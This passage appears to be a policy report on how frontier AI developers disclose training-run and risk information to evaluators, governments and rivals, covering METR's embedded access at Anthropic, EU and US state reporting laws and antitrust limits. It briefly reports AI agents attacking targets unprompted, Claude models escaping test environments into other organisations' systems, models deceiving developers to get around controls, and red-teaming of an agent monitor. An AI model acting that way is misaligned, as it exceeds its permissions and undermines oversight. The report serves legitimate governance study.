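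This is a good reason to withhold methods but a weaker one to withhold growth rates, because a rival cannot copy a growth rate. The rival can learn from it that faster progress is possible, but METR had already revealed that in its headline estimate.

METR objected more to the combined effect of the redactions than to any single one. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Hiding the evidence would have mattered less if it had been clear, since most competent readers would have reached the same conclusion. METR wrote that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for such an important question.

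Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra had made a broader version of this argument in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. An evaluator's verdict is therefore a judgement about uncertain evidence, and others need to see that evidence to develop common standards.

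A reader can test some of METR's conclusions better than others:

| METR's conclusion | What a reader can check | What rests on METR's word |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are rising about 1.9 times as fast | Scores of released models, by testing them again | Scores of unreleased models |
| Faster growth in compute is not the cause | Rough agreement with outside estimates | Anthropic's own compute records |
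| AI explains most of the speed-up | Whether the published reasoning makes sense | Interviews and internal analyses |
| No major bottleneck is in sight | Whether progress slows over the following year | The analysis of each bottleneck, which Anthropic redacted |

The forecast about bottlenecks is useful because events will test it. However, a reader deciding in November 2026 whether to support a slowdown cannot wait a year to find out whether the forecast was right.

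According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so the data apparently changed their minds. That makes it less likely that they simply confirmed their own beliefs, but they may still have seen a selection of data that would have persuaded anyone.

thezvi wants Congress to see the full report and to subpoena Anthropic for it if necessary. Congressional staff could then check whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence without making that evidence public, although each additional reader increases the risk of a leak.

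The public version also listed three unreleased models under codenames, with training runs that ended in July, August–September and September–October, as The Indian Express reported. Developers rarely reveal such information. A month later, Anthropic's published loss curve included unreleased models dated August, September and November. A rival could try to match the two lists and estimate how long the company takes to get from the end of a run to a measured result. The match would be a guess, but it shows that two separately approved disclosures can reveal more together than either does alone.

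### Evaluators with employee-like access

The November report came from a single project. A more permanent arrangement began with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay dated 12 September. The essay cited the accelerating pace of AI research and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets without being asked to. It proposed that companies slow the improvement of their models, and that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Without them, other companies could not verify that a developer had slowed down as promised.

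Amodei committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for others. Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

The companies were less open in negotiations at first. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access* relays a Reuters report that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible, and on 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. It plans three levels of access:

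| Level | What evaluators see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (includes the biosecurity group SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Findings that Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly dispute |
| Third (METR only) | About as much as an employee | Much the same as the second level |

McCandlish described the arrangement as separate from the study of AI acceleration, and its terms favour METR more. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that study. Under this arrangement, it can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But Anthropic regards information about compute and training as commercially sensitive,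 so an embedded evaluator may learn the size of a run without being free to publish it.

Anthropic still does not share customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. It withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals, but it will consider sharing it where the need is strong enough, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains.

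Withholding the architecture does not prevent an evaluator from checking a compute figure against hardware records. The restriction is also harder to maintain than it looks. Suppose an evaluator learns that a pretraining run used 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and processed 20 trillion tokens. Rearranging the standard formula gives the number of active parameters:

(2.4 × 10²⁵) ÷ (6 × 2 × 10¹³) = 2 × 10¹¹, or 200 billion

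Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is limited because Anthropic chose METR, while banks do not choose their regulators. CNA reports experts' concern that evaluators selected by the companies may not be independent. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed in November that legislation include embedded evaluators. Such a law could make the evaluators more independent if it also prevented companies from choosing them.

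### Who may talk to an evaluator

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed terms for such work. According to CNA, METR wants developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. METR says the proposal is meant to better inform the public about loss-of-control risks.

Each term addresses a way a company could influence the result. An employee may hold back if a manager is listening, and a finding published six months late cannot affect a decision made in the meantime. If METR discloses that it asked for compute records and did not get them, readers know not to treat the lack of findings about compute as reassurance.

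Five days earlier, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

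The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public accounts do not settle who is right, because neither side has shown what the researchers passed on or which rule it broke. OpenAI could have had a legitimate reason to object if the researchers sent protected material through an insecure channel, even to an approved recipient. The dismissals could still deter colleagues who never broke a rule. An employee who is unsure whether a remark about a training run is permitted will probably say nothing, leaving the evaluator unaware of what it missed.

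Anthropic's terms reduce uncertainty about what staff may share with the METR team. They tell staff that, outside the excluded categories, they may share information as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. A reporting scheme for training runs would need a similar written rule and a named contact who can approve doubtful cases quickly. It would also need to protect employees who follow the rule in good faith but share too much.

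### One evaluator for several developers

METR has worked with most of the leading companies. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, finished three weeks of attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. Accenture, a consultancy that will also place evaluators at Anthropic, plans to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

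An evaluator with access to several companies could produce figures that no single company can. It could count compute and calculate the rate of progress the same way at each company, which would show whether Anthropic's doubling is typical of the industry. It could also notice omissions. If three developers each spent about a fifth of their training compute on synthetic data and a fourth reported spending none, the evaluator would know to ask the fourth where its training text came from.

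The same evaluator could also leak every company's secrets. A shared auditor in coordinated pausing would have the same drawback. METR (2026) says it tries to prevent leaks by assigning information to six levels of confidentiality and letting only the researchers who work on an unreleased model see its outputs. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows the developer. METR also warns staff not to confirm that they *lack* access to a model, because a few such denials would reveal by elimination which models they can access. It discourages them from saying that no developer is close to some ability, since a listener may assume that METR has seen all the unreleased models.

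METR had two security incidents in 2026. In March, a flaw in one researcher's software exposed a key for accessing publicly available models. An attacker used the key for three weeks and spent about $600,000 in computing credits, according to METR (2026). METR missed the activity partly because its own tests produce heavy traffic, and partly because a developer had donated the credits, so there was no bill to notice. In May, hackers probed METR's public systems while a bug left unpublished evaluation data open to anyone who found out how to exploit it. Staff had accidentally included some outputs from non-public models in that data.

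METR believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case. Its most secret category of information, which covers architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents, was apparently not exposed. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones. Still, METR learned of the May bug from an outside researcher, and a better-informed attacker might have found the bug first.

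Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. Such restrictions limit the damage from a breach, but they also prevent comparisons between developers. If METR placed a similar team at OpenAI under the same rule, neither team could tell whether the two companies counted compute in the same way.

METR could let each team calculate a few agreed figures under common rules and pass only those to a small comparison group. A breach of that group would expose the size and timing of every company's runs, but no code, architecture or interview notes. The group would therefore need strong security even though it would hold only a few figures.

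## What governments already receive in confidence

A public authority can require developers to provide figures that METR can only request. The European Union now requires them to report training compute, and the United States briefly did too. The American states that have since passed frontier AI laws use compute to decide which developers must report, but don't require them to disclose the amount.

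### The American duty to report training runs

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to report training runs before they happened. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. A company that was developing a sufficiently large model, or intended to, had to tell the federal government about:

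- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from intruders
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- the results of its tests for dangerous abilities

The order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the data was mainly biological sequences. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report the location and total computing power of each. The threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 100,000 chips if each can perform 10¹⁵.

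In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed turning this into a quarterly survey. A company would notify the bureau if it planned to start a run above 10²⁶ operations, or acquire a large cluster, within the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Company A, the invented developer that starts a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 1 March, would have had to declare the run the previous autumn.

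Under the Defense Production Act, officials may not disclose answers that a company has asked them to keep confidential unless the President decides that secrecy would harm national defence. An official who wilfully breaks that rule faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, as does a company representative who wilfully refuses to answer.

The bureau never issued a final rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and the reporting duty ended with it. The survey would have given officials earlier notice than any duty now in force, but it depended on an order that the next president could revoke.

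### The European Union collects the compute figure

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model exceeding that threshold or of learning that it will. Developers allocate compute in advance, so they usually know before the run ends. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before a large pretraining run begins.

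Company A would therefore have to notify the Commission at about the start of its run. Even if it waited until it had crossed the line, at a steady pace it would get there on the second day:

184 days × (10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁷) = 1.84 days

The notification must contain enough information to show that the model meets the threshold. A developer could arguably do this without giving an exact figure, since runs of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 10²⁷ FLOP both qualify. The technical documentation must be more exact, stating the computing resources used (for example in FLOP), the training time and the energy consumption. The developer keeps this document up to date, but the Commission's AI Office and national authorities see the final figure only if they request the document.

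Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk. For most models on the list, readers can tell that the compute exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP but not by how much.

The act also requires a developer to disclose its model's architecture and parameter count to other companies that build products on the model, subject to protection for trade secrets. A rival that was also a customer could use the parameter count in the standard formula for estimating training compute, but would still have to guess the number of training tokens.

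Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act's main weakness for this purpose is that it regulates models placed on the European market, so the duty applies less clearly to a large model that a company keeps for itself, perhaps to generate training data for smaller ones.

### California's incident reports and quarterly summaries

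The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Under the recitals of the EU act, the total also includes the generation of synthetic data. For the invented model with 200 billion active parameters, the total would be 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP under California's law and 4.0 × 10²⁵ under the EU's.

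The California law does not require developers to report either total. Developers instead send two kinds of report to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which accepts both through a confidential online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

The first is a report on a "critical safety incident", due within 15 days of discovery. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report gives the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies, and states whether it involved internal use of the model.

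The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts once it has happened. The only incident that counts without any harm having occurred is one in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

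Company A's discovery on 1 June would not qualify, because a checkpoint that could guide a novice through making a virus has not yet hurt anyone. Several real incidents probably fall outside the definition too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions four cases in which Claude models left a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. This law would not have required Anthropic to report them unless the models had also deceived the company or somebody had been hurt.

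The second kind of report could catch such cases earlier. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses, so a company could arguably report less often during a busy period. The summary also depends on the company having made an assessment.

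It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less, so the summaries may not cover them, however capable they are. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, which gives the state a chance to address this. The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

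California exempts both kinds of report from public records requests, and only staff with a specific need to know may see the internal-use summaries. After considering trade secrets and security, the Office or the Attorney General may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but rival developers are not among the listed recipients.

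From 1 January 2027 the Office must also produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about incidents. This is an example of aggregated disclosure required by law, though it covers incidents rather than training runs. Because the definition of an incident is so narrow, the first reports may cover very few.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor had it rewritten to match California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same four items for an incident report. New York also requires confidential quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, as Charnock and colleagues note.

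New York requires incident reports within 72 hours rather than 15 days, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will receive the reports and enforce the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking power as broad. A rule requiring developers to include training compute in the quarterly summary may be easier to obtain than a new statute, though a developer could challenge it as going beyond the act.

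Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor can notice what a company left out of its reports, a check that neither California's nor New York's law provides. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained the requirement when the governor signed the bill in July 2026.

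### The duties compared

| Duty | Trigger | Timing | Compute reported? | Who sees it | What reaches the public | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order and proposed survey (ended January 2025) | Run above 10²⁶ operations, or a very large cluster | Quarterly, up to six months before the run | Threshold crossed; details on questioning | Commerce Department | Nothing from a named company without its consent or a presidential decision | $10,000 or a year in prison |
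| EU notification and documentation | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of crossing the line or expecting to | Yes, in full if officials request the documentation | European Commission and national authorities | A list of models | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California incident report | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No | Office of Emergency Services, and other public bodies it chooses | A yearly anonymised, aggregated report | $1 million per violation |
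| California internal-use summary | An assessment of catastrophic risk by a large developer | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | No | Staff with a need to know | Nothing | $1 million per violation |
| New York incident report and internal-use summary (from January 2027) | As in California | 72 hours for incidents; quarterly for summaries | No | Office in the Department of Financial Services | The developer's published safety framework and model reports | $1 million for a first violation |

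California's maximum penalty is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and a far smaller share for Google or Meta. The EU's maximum for a company with €50 billion in revenue is €1.5 billion, or 3%.

### Could an official pass on a pooled figure?

No duty in the table requires anyone to share one developer's training compute figures with another developer. An official who wanted to tell the group that its combined compute had doubled would have to find a legal basis for doing so.

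Article 78 of the EU AI Act protects confidential business information. The Commission could probably still publish a total covering enough companies, because it is hard to argue that a total is confidential if nobody can work out a company's share from it. With only three or four contributors, a total can reveal one company's figure, and Article 78 would then be an obstacle to publishing it. The Commission may share individual companies' information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality agreement, but the act does not provide a similar way to share it with rival companies.

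The Bureau of Industry and Security has long surveyed other industries under the Defense Production Act and published the combined answers. It could have done the same with the former US survey on AI, provided the totals did not disclose any one company's confidential answers.

California's law is less clear. It requires the state to publish pooled information about incidents but does not address pooling the internal-use summaries. The exemption from records requests is not an obstacle, since an exemption normally lets an agency refuse a request without barring it from releasing the information. The need-to-know rule is more of a problem, because it covers the reports themselves and a cautious lawyer might extend it to totals taken from them. In any case, the state has no compute figures to pool unless developers volunteer them.

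An official can also use a confidential figure without passing it on. If the Commission knew that one developer had found a dangerous ability at a certain amount of compute, it could ask all developers near that level how they were testing for that ability. The developers would learn what to look for, but the more precisely the Commission chose whom to ask, the more they could infer about the confidential figure.

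### Separating public answers from private reports

Neither California's law nor the EU's code of practice for these models specifies what a report on internal use should contain. Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions for such reports. They suggest that a developer answer each one briefly for the public, perhaps with redactions, and in more detail for a regulator or an evaluator such as METR.

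One question close to the subject of training runs is what share of a company's internal inference (running finished models, as opposed to training them) goes to the models it uses for sensitive work such as AI research. The answer would be an average over the previous month. An increase could mean that AI was doing more of the research, which officials would want to know early.

Rivals would want to know it too. The paper warns that details about how a company allocates its compute could reveal a new pretraining run long before release, and that a visible shift towards internal research could push competitors to do the same. It proposes a different remedy for each degree of sensitivity:

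- The developer publishes a rescaled figure that shows the trend but not the amount. It might say that internal use had risen from 100 to 140 on an index, without giving the number of chip-hours.
- If no summary is safe, or if publication could speed up a race, the figure goes only to regulators or to third parties under a non-disclosure agreement.
- Facts about how an internal model relates to the company's products go to auditors and regulators first and to the public after a short delay.

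The last of these is a small example of staged disclosure. Reports would be due every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changed significantly. Officials would therefore learn of Company A's discovery before the next quarterly date, provided A accepted that a dangerous new ability counted as a significant change.

The paper also suggests starting with four questions because they offer the most benefit for the least risk. They cover which behaviours the company monitors, how its internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards it uses and how much human review its training code gets. Compute is not among them, so even researchers who favour much more disclosure treat it as one of the harder things to ask for.

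They concede that nobody can easily verify such a report, but argue that developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record can be used against them later. That seems optimistic, since METR needed confidential data to find the understatement in Anthropic's public risk report.

### Risk assessments before training begins

Most of the state duties begin once a model exists. In his second essay on pacing AI development, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a law whose duties would begin earlier. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that companies would have to assess the risks each time they started developing a new model or deployed one internally. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that the assessment would cover safety, alignment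 and security, and that companies would have to disclose serious incidents publicly.

According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, the plan would send sensitive material to independent evaluators or regulators without necessarily making it public. The government could block training or internal use as well as release. A regulator with that power would need to know about a run in advance, and could hardly judge it without asking how large it would be.

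A company writing such an assessment has no finished model to test, so it has to extrapolate from smaller models and the planned compute. This is hard because, as Pachocki admitted, abilities are difficult to predict from loss. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think this defeats the approach. Common Dreams (2026) quotes their warning that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Their objection is strong if the assessment is used as a permit but weaker if it is used as notice, because a regulator that knew the dates and planned compute would at least know when to test the checkpoints.

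thezvi has a more practical worry, that a company could meet the requirement with a document written to satisfy the law. According to thezvi, Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's law and another that guides its real decisions.

Anthropic has also lobbied for less than the essay proposes. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the company circulated a draft federal bill in October. Under the bill, registered evaluators would report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of concluding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would have overridden some state laws, including California's, while the essay would leave states free to go further. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, expects Anthropic to keep opposing strong laws in practice.

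The draft bill also led to a factual dispute that a compute report could have settled. A critic quoted by Hot Air said the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP was a hundred times too low because today's frontier models use about 10²⁷. Three days after the article, Anthropic disclosed information about its own models that undercut that claim.

### Is a government the right recipient?

The best argument for a government recipient is that it can require every company to report, even those that would not volunteer. Meta, for example, is not among the companies planning SAFA, but it can't opt out of a statute. The law can also punish lies. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for honest and reasonable mistakes. It also bars developers from silencing safety staff who report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the authorities.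 A private body that promises confidentiality can't exempt its files from a court order or a records request.

Leaks are a serious risk despite the confidentiality rules. The rules restrain honest officials, but a government file listing the location, size and dates of every large training run would attract foreign intelligence services. California can also pass incident reports to its legislature and other agencies, which exposes them to more readers with varying levels of security. One advantage of the narrower American laws is that a state agency cannot leak compute figures it never collects.

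Companies have good reason to worry that officials will use their reports politically. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. An administration in a dispute with a developer could use advance notice of the developer's next training run as leverage, or to favour a competitor. Anthropic's draft bill would have let only a federal judge suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request, and would have expressly barred every other agency and official from doing so. A similar limit on how officials may use reported compute would make companies more willing to give accurate figures, but it would also prevent some legitimate uses, such as deciding which run to inspect first.

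The other common objection is that governments lack the staff to understand what they receive. Some of SAFA's planners doubted that even the federal testing centre would have them, and an emergency management office or a banking regulator will find it harder still to judge whether a summary of catastrophic risk is sound. Officials can check a compute figure more easily, by comparing it with the number of chips, the length of the run and the electricity bill. California and New York have therefore asked for the kind of report that their officials are least able to verify, without asking for compute, which is one of the few numbers a small team could check.

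## Antitrust law and what a pooled figure reveals

A developer that reports its training compute to a government faces little antitrust risk. The risk arises when rivals learn one another's figures, because antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on and sometimes what they may tell each other. Sharing only a pooled figure lowers that risk, but with so few frontier developers, a total can still reveal a lot about one of them.

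### Training plans and threat reports in law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American law of 1890, bans agreements that restrain trade, though courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or restricting output, as illegal "per se", regardless of their effect on the market. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

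An agreement to limit training compute could count as a restriction of output, even if its purpose is safety. A mere exchange of information is less risky. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to it and consider how concentrated the market is, whether the information is recent, detailed or about the future, and whether customers can see it too.

Two Supreme Court cases from the timber trade show roughly what information competitors may share. In 1921 the Court ruled against hardwood producers who had sent their trade association detailed reports on sales, stocks and expected production, while the association's staff urged them not to produce too much. In 1925 it allowed makers of maple flooring to circulate average costs and past sales figures that did not identify individual companies.

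A plan for a training run looks more like the hardwood reports. Its start date, budget and compute indicate what a company will be able to sell next year, in a market with a handful of leading sellers. Sharing details of a jailbreak helps a rival fix a filter and has little bearing on when either company will release a model. A legal analysis on Mondaq similarly treats information about model capabilities, release timing and training investment as closer to what antitrust law forbids than threat indicators or incident reports are.

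An exchange can also become evidence of a secret agreement. Suppose Company A tells Company B in confidence that it has postponed a run from March to May, and B then postpones its own. B may have had independent reasons, but a plaintiff could use the message to argue that the two had agreed to slow down. The argument would be weaker if B had learned of the delay from a public announcement.

Good motives offer limited protection under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, thinks this ruling may prevent officials from weighing safety benefits against lost competition.

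In a 2014 joint statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce US antitrust law, said that antitrust was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The statement concerned technical material such as the traces an attack leaves and ways to block it. The agencies did not extend this assurance to information about output or strategic plans, which a report on a future training run would contain.

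The statement also described only how two federal agencies would enforce the law. Private plaintiffs and state governments could still sue, so Congress passed a statute the following year protecting the sharing of cyber-threat information. Even that protection is insecure, since a long-term renewal was held up in Congress in June 2026, according to ArcaMax.

European law is at least as strict. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes that the European Commission can act against an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, competitors may break the law simply by discussing subjects such as future production capacity and future product characteristics. Market concentration also matters. In 1992 the Commission prohibited an exchange of British tractor registration data in a market where four companies made about 80% of sales, and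 the EU's highest court upheld the decision.

### Do developers need a waiver?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in his September essay on pacing AI development that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and he mentioned "waivers of antitrust restrictions" in a footnote. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes his request as a narrow waiver for coordination on safety measures.

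Three days after the essay, however, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no waiver for the safety talks they were already holding, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. OpenAI and Anthropic may disagree less than they seem to, because Lehane was describing safety talks and Amodei was proposing limits on development. An exchange of compute figures falls somewhere between the two.

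Current and former antitrust officials mostly oppose an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suspects the companies of "moat-digging", or using regulation to keep challengers out. His predecessor Lina Khan argues that existing law can deal with dangerous or untested products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

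Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in September, also thought existing law could accommodate safety work, and he was the most encouraging of the four. He said the government was considering updating its 2014 statement to cover AI, and he offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that nobody had asked for one as of 17 September. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that by October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

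Private plaintiffs can sue even when an official is supportive. About a week after Amodei's essay, Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that four consumers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI, and their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one.

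The suit may fail, since public support for the same idea is weak evidence of an agreement. But a private log of each company's planned runs would give the next plaintiffs much better evidence. They could ask a court to order the companies or the trusted third party to hand over the log. Successful plaintiffs in American antitrust cases can collect three times their losses.

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Just Security objects that this often takes months, which is too slow for researchers who have found an urgent flaw. The delay matters less for a reporting scheme, because its founders would need only one letter, obtained before the scheme opened. Most of the Chamber's experts rejected an antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance, and several suggested business review letters. A favourable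 letter would not bind private plaintiffs, but courts can treat the agencies' views as persuasive.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Companies could exchange information about six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation or threatening use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran
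- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system
- self-improvement by AI that could lead to any of these
- vulnerability to unauthorised access that could do so, or that benefits one of the four countries

They could also agree to delay or limit training to reduce such a risk, provided they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the scope of the restriction.

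To meet the bill's demanding conditions, companies must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of security, which the bill defines as allowing no more than an insubstantial part for any other purpose. Recipients need internal controls to limit other uses of the information. A company that is sued must prove that it met the test, and the government could still ask a court to stop a well-meant arrangement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

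The bill would protect some reports about training runs better than others. If A's unfinished model helped testers design a virus, A could warn B about it and probably state the approximate compute at which the ability appeared. A routine notice that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP will start on 1 March is harder to defend, because nobody has yet found a danger. A could argue that the bill covers the *potential* for harm during training and that any run that large has some. The bill doesn't mention compute or run size, so a court would have to decide whether it protects such a notice.

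Another clause denies protection to exchanges of cost information, and a report on a run comes close to that. A's run uses 200,000 chips for 184 days, or about 883 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a rival could estimate the cost:

883 million × $2 ≈ $1.8 billion

Reporting total operations without the number of chips would make this estimate less precise. The bill expressly covers concealed AI development by China that threatens national security, so American developers could compare evidence about a secret Chinese run with more confidence than they could discuss their own schedules.

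*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) names the Frontier Model Forum as one channel the bill's exemption would cover. The bill's listed endorsers include Google but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

The strongest evidence that a law is needed comes from Chris Meserole, the Forum's director. He testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security quotes him in support of the bill and considers abuse of the exemption highly unlikely, but its authors helped develop the proposal and advised the sponsors.

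Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* cites a September Bloomberg report that Congress had folded the bill into the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill in early December, and the final text may not include the exemption.

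### When rivals are also shareholders

Antitrust law discourages developers from telling rivals too much, but securities law can penalize them for withholding information from investors. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States, as Anthropic plans to, must disclose the facts a reasonable investor would consider important, and investors can sue over a false or misleading offering document. A delay to a large run, like the one Anthropic told investors about in October, may well be such a fact.

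A listed company must also follow Regulation FD, which bars it from giving important unpublished information only to selected investors or market professionals. The rule does not normally cover a report to a competitor, but some frontier developers own parts of others. Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, by the newsletter commentator aicentral. Google also owns shares in Anthropic, so if Anthropic were listed, a report that reached Google could count as selective disclosure to an investor.

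The rule makes an exception for recipients who expressly agree to keep the information confidential, so a reporting scheme could comply by having recipients sign a confidentiality agreement. The scheme would also need to restrict share trading, because an employee of the trusted third party who learned that Google had abandoned its largest run could profit by selling Google shares before the news became public.

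These duties also affect staged disclosure. A developer could not promise its rivals that a cancelled run would stay secret for a year if it planned to sell shares in the meantime. The scheme would have to let any developer publish its own information early when the law required it.

### The former safety zone for pooled data

Until 2023, American companies had written instructions for pooling sensitive data. They came from policy statements on health care that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in the 1990s, telling hospitals and doctors how to survey prices and wages without expecting a challenge from the government. Lawyers in other industries used them as a general guide. A survey fell within the "safety zone" if it met these terms:

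- A third party managed it.
- The data were more than three months old.
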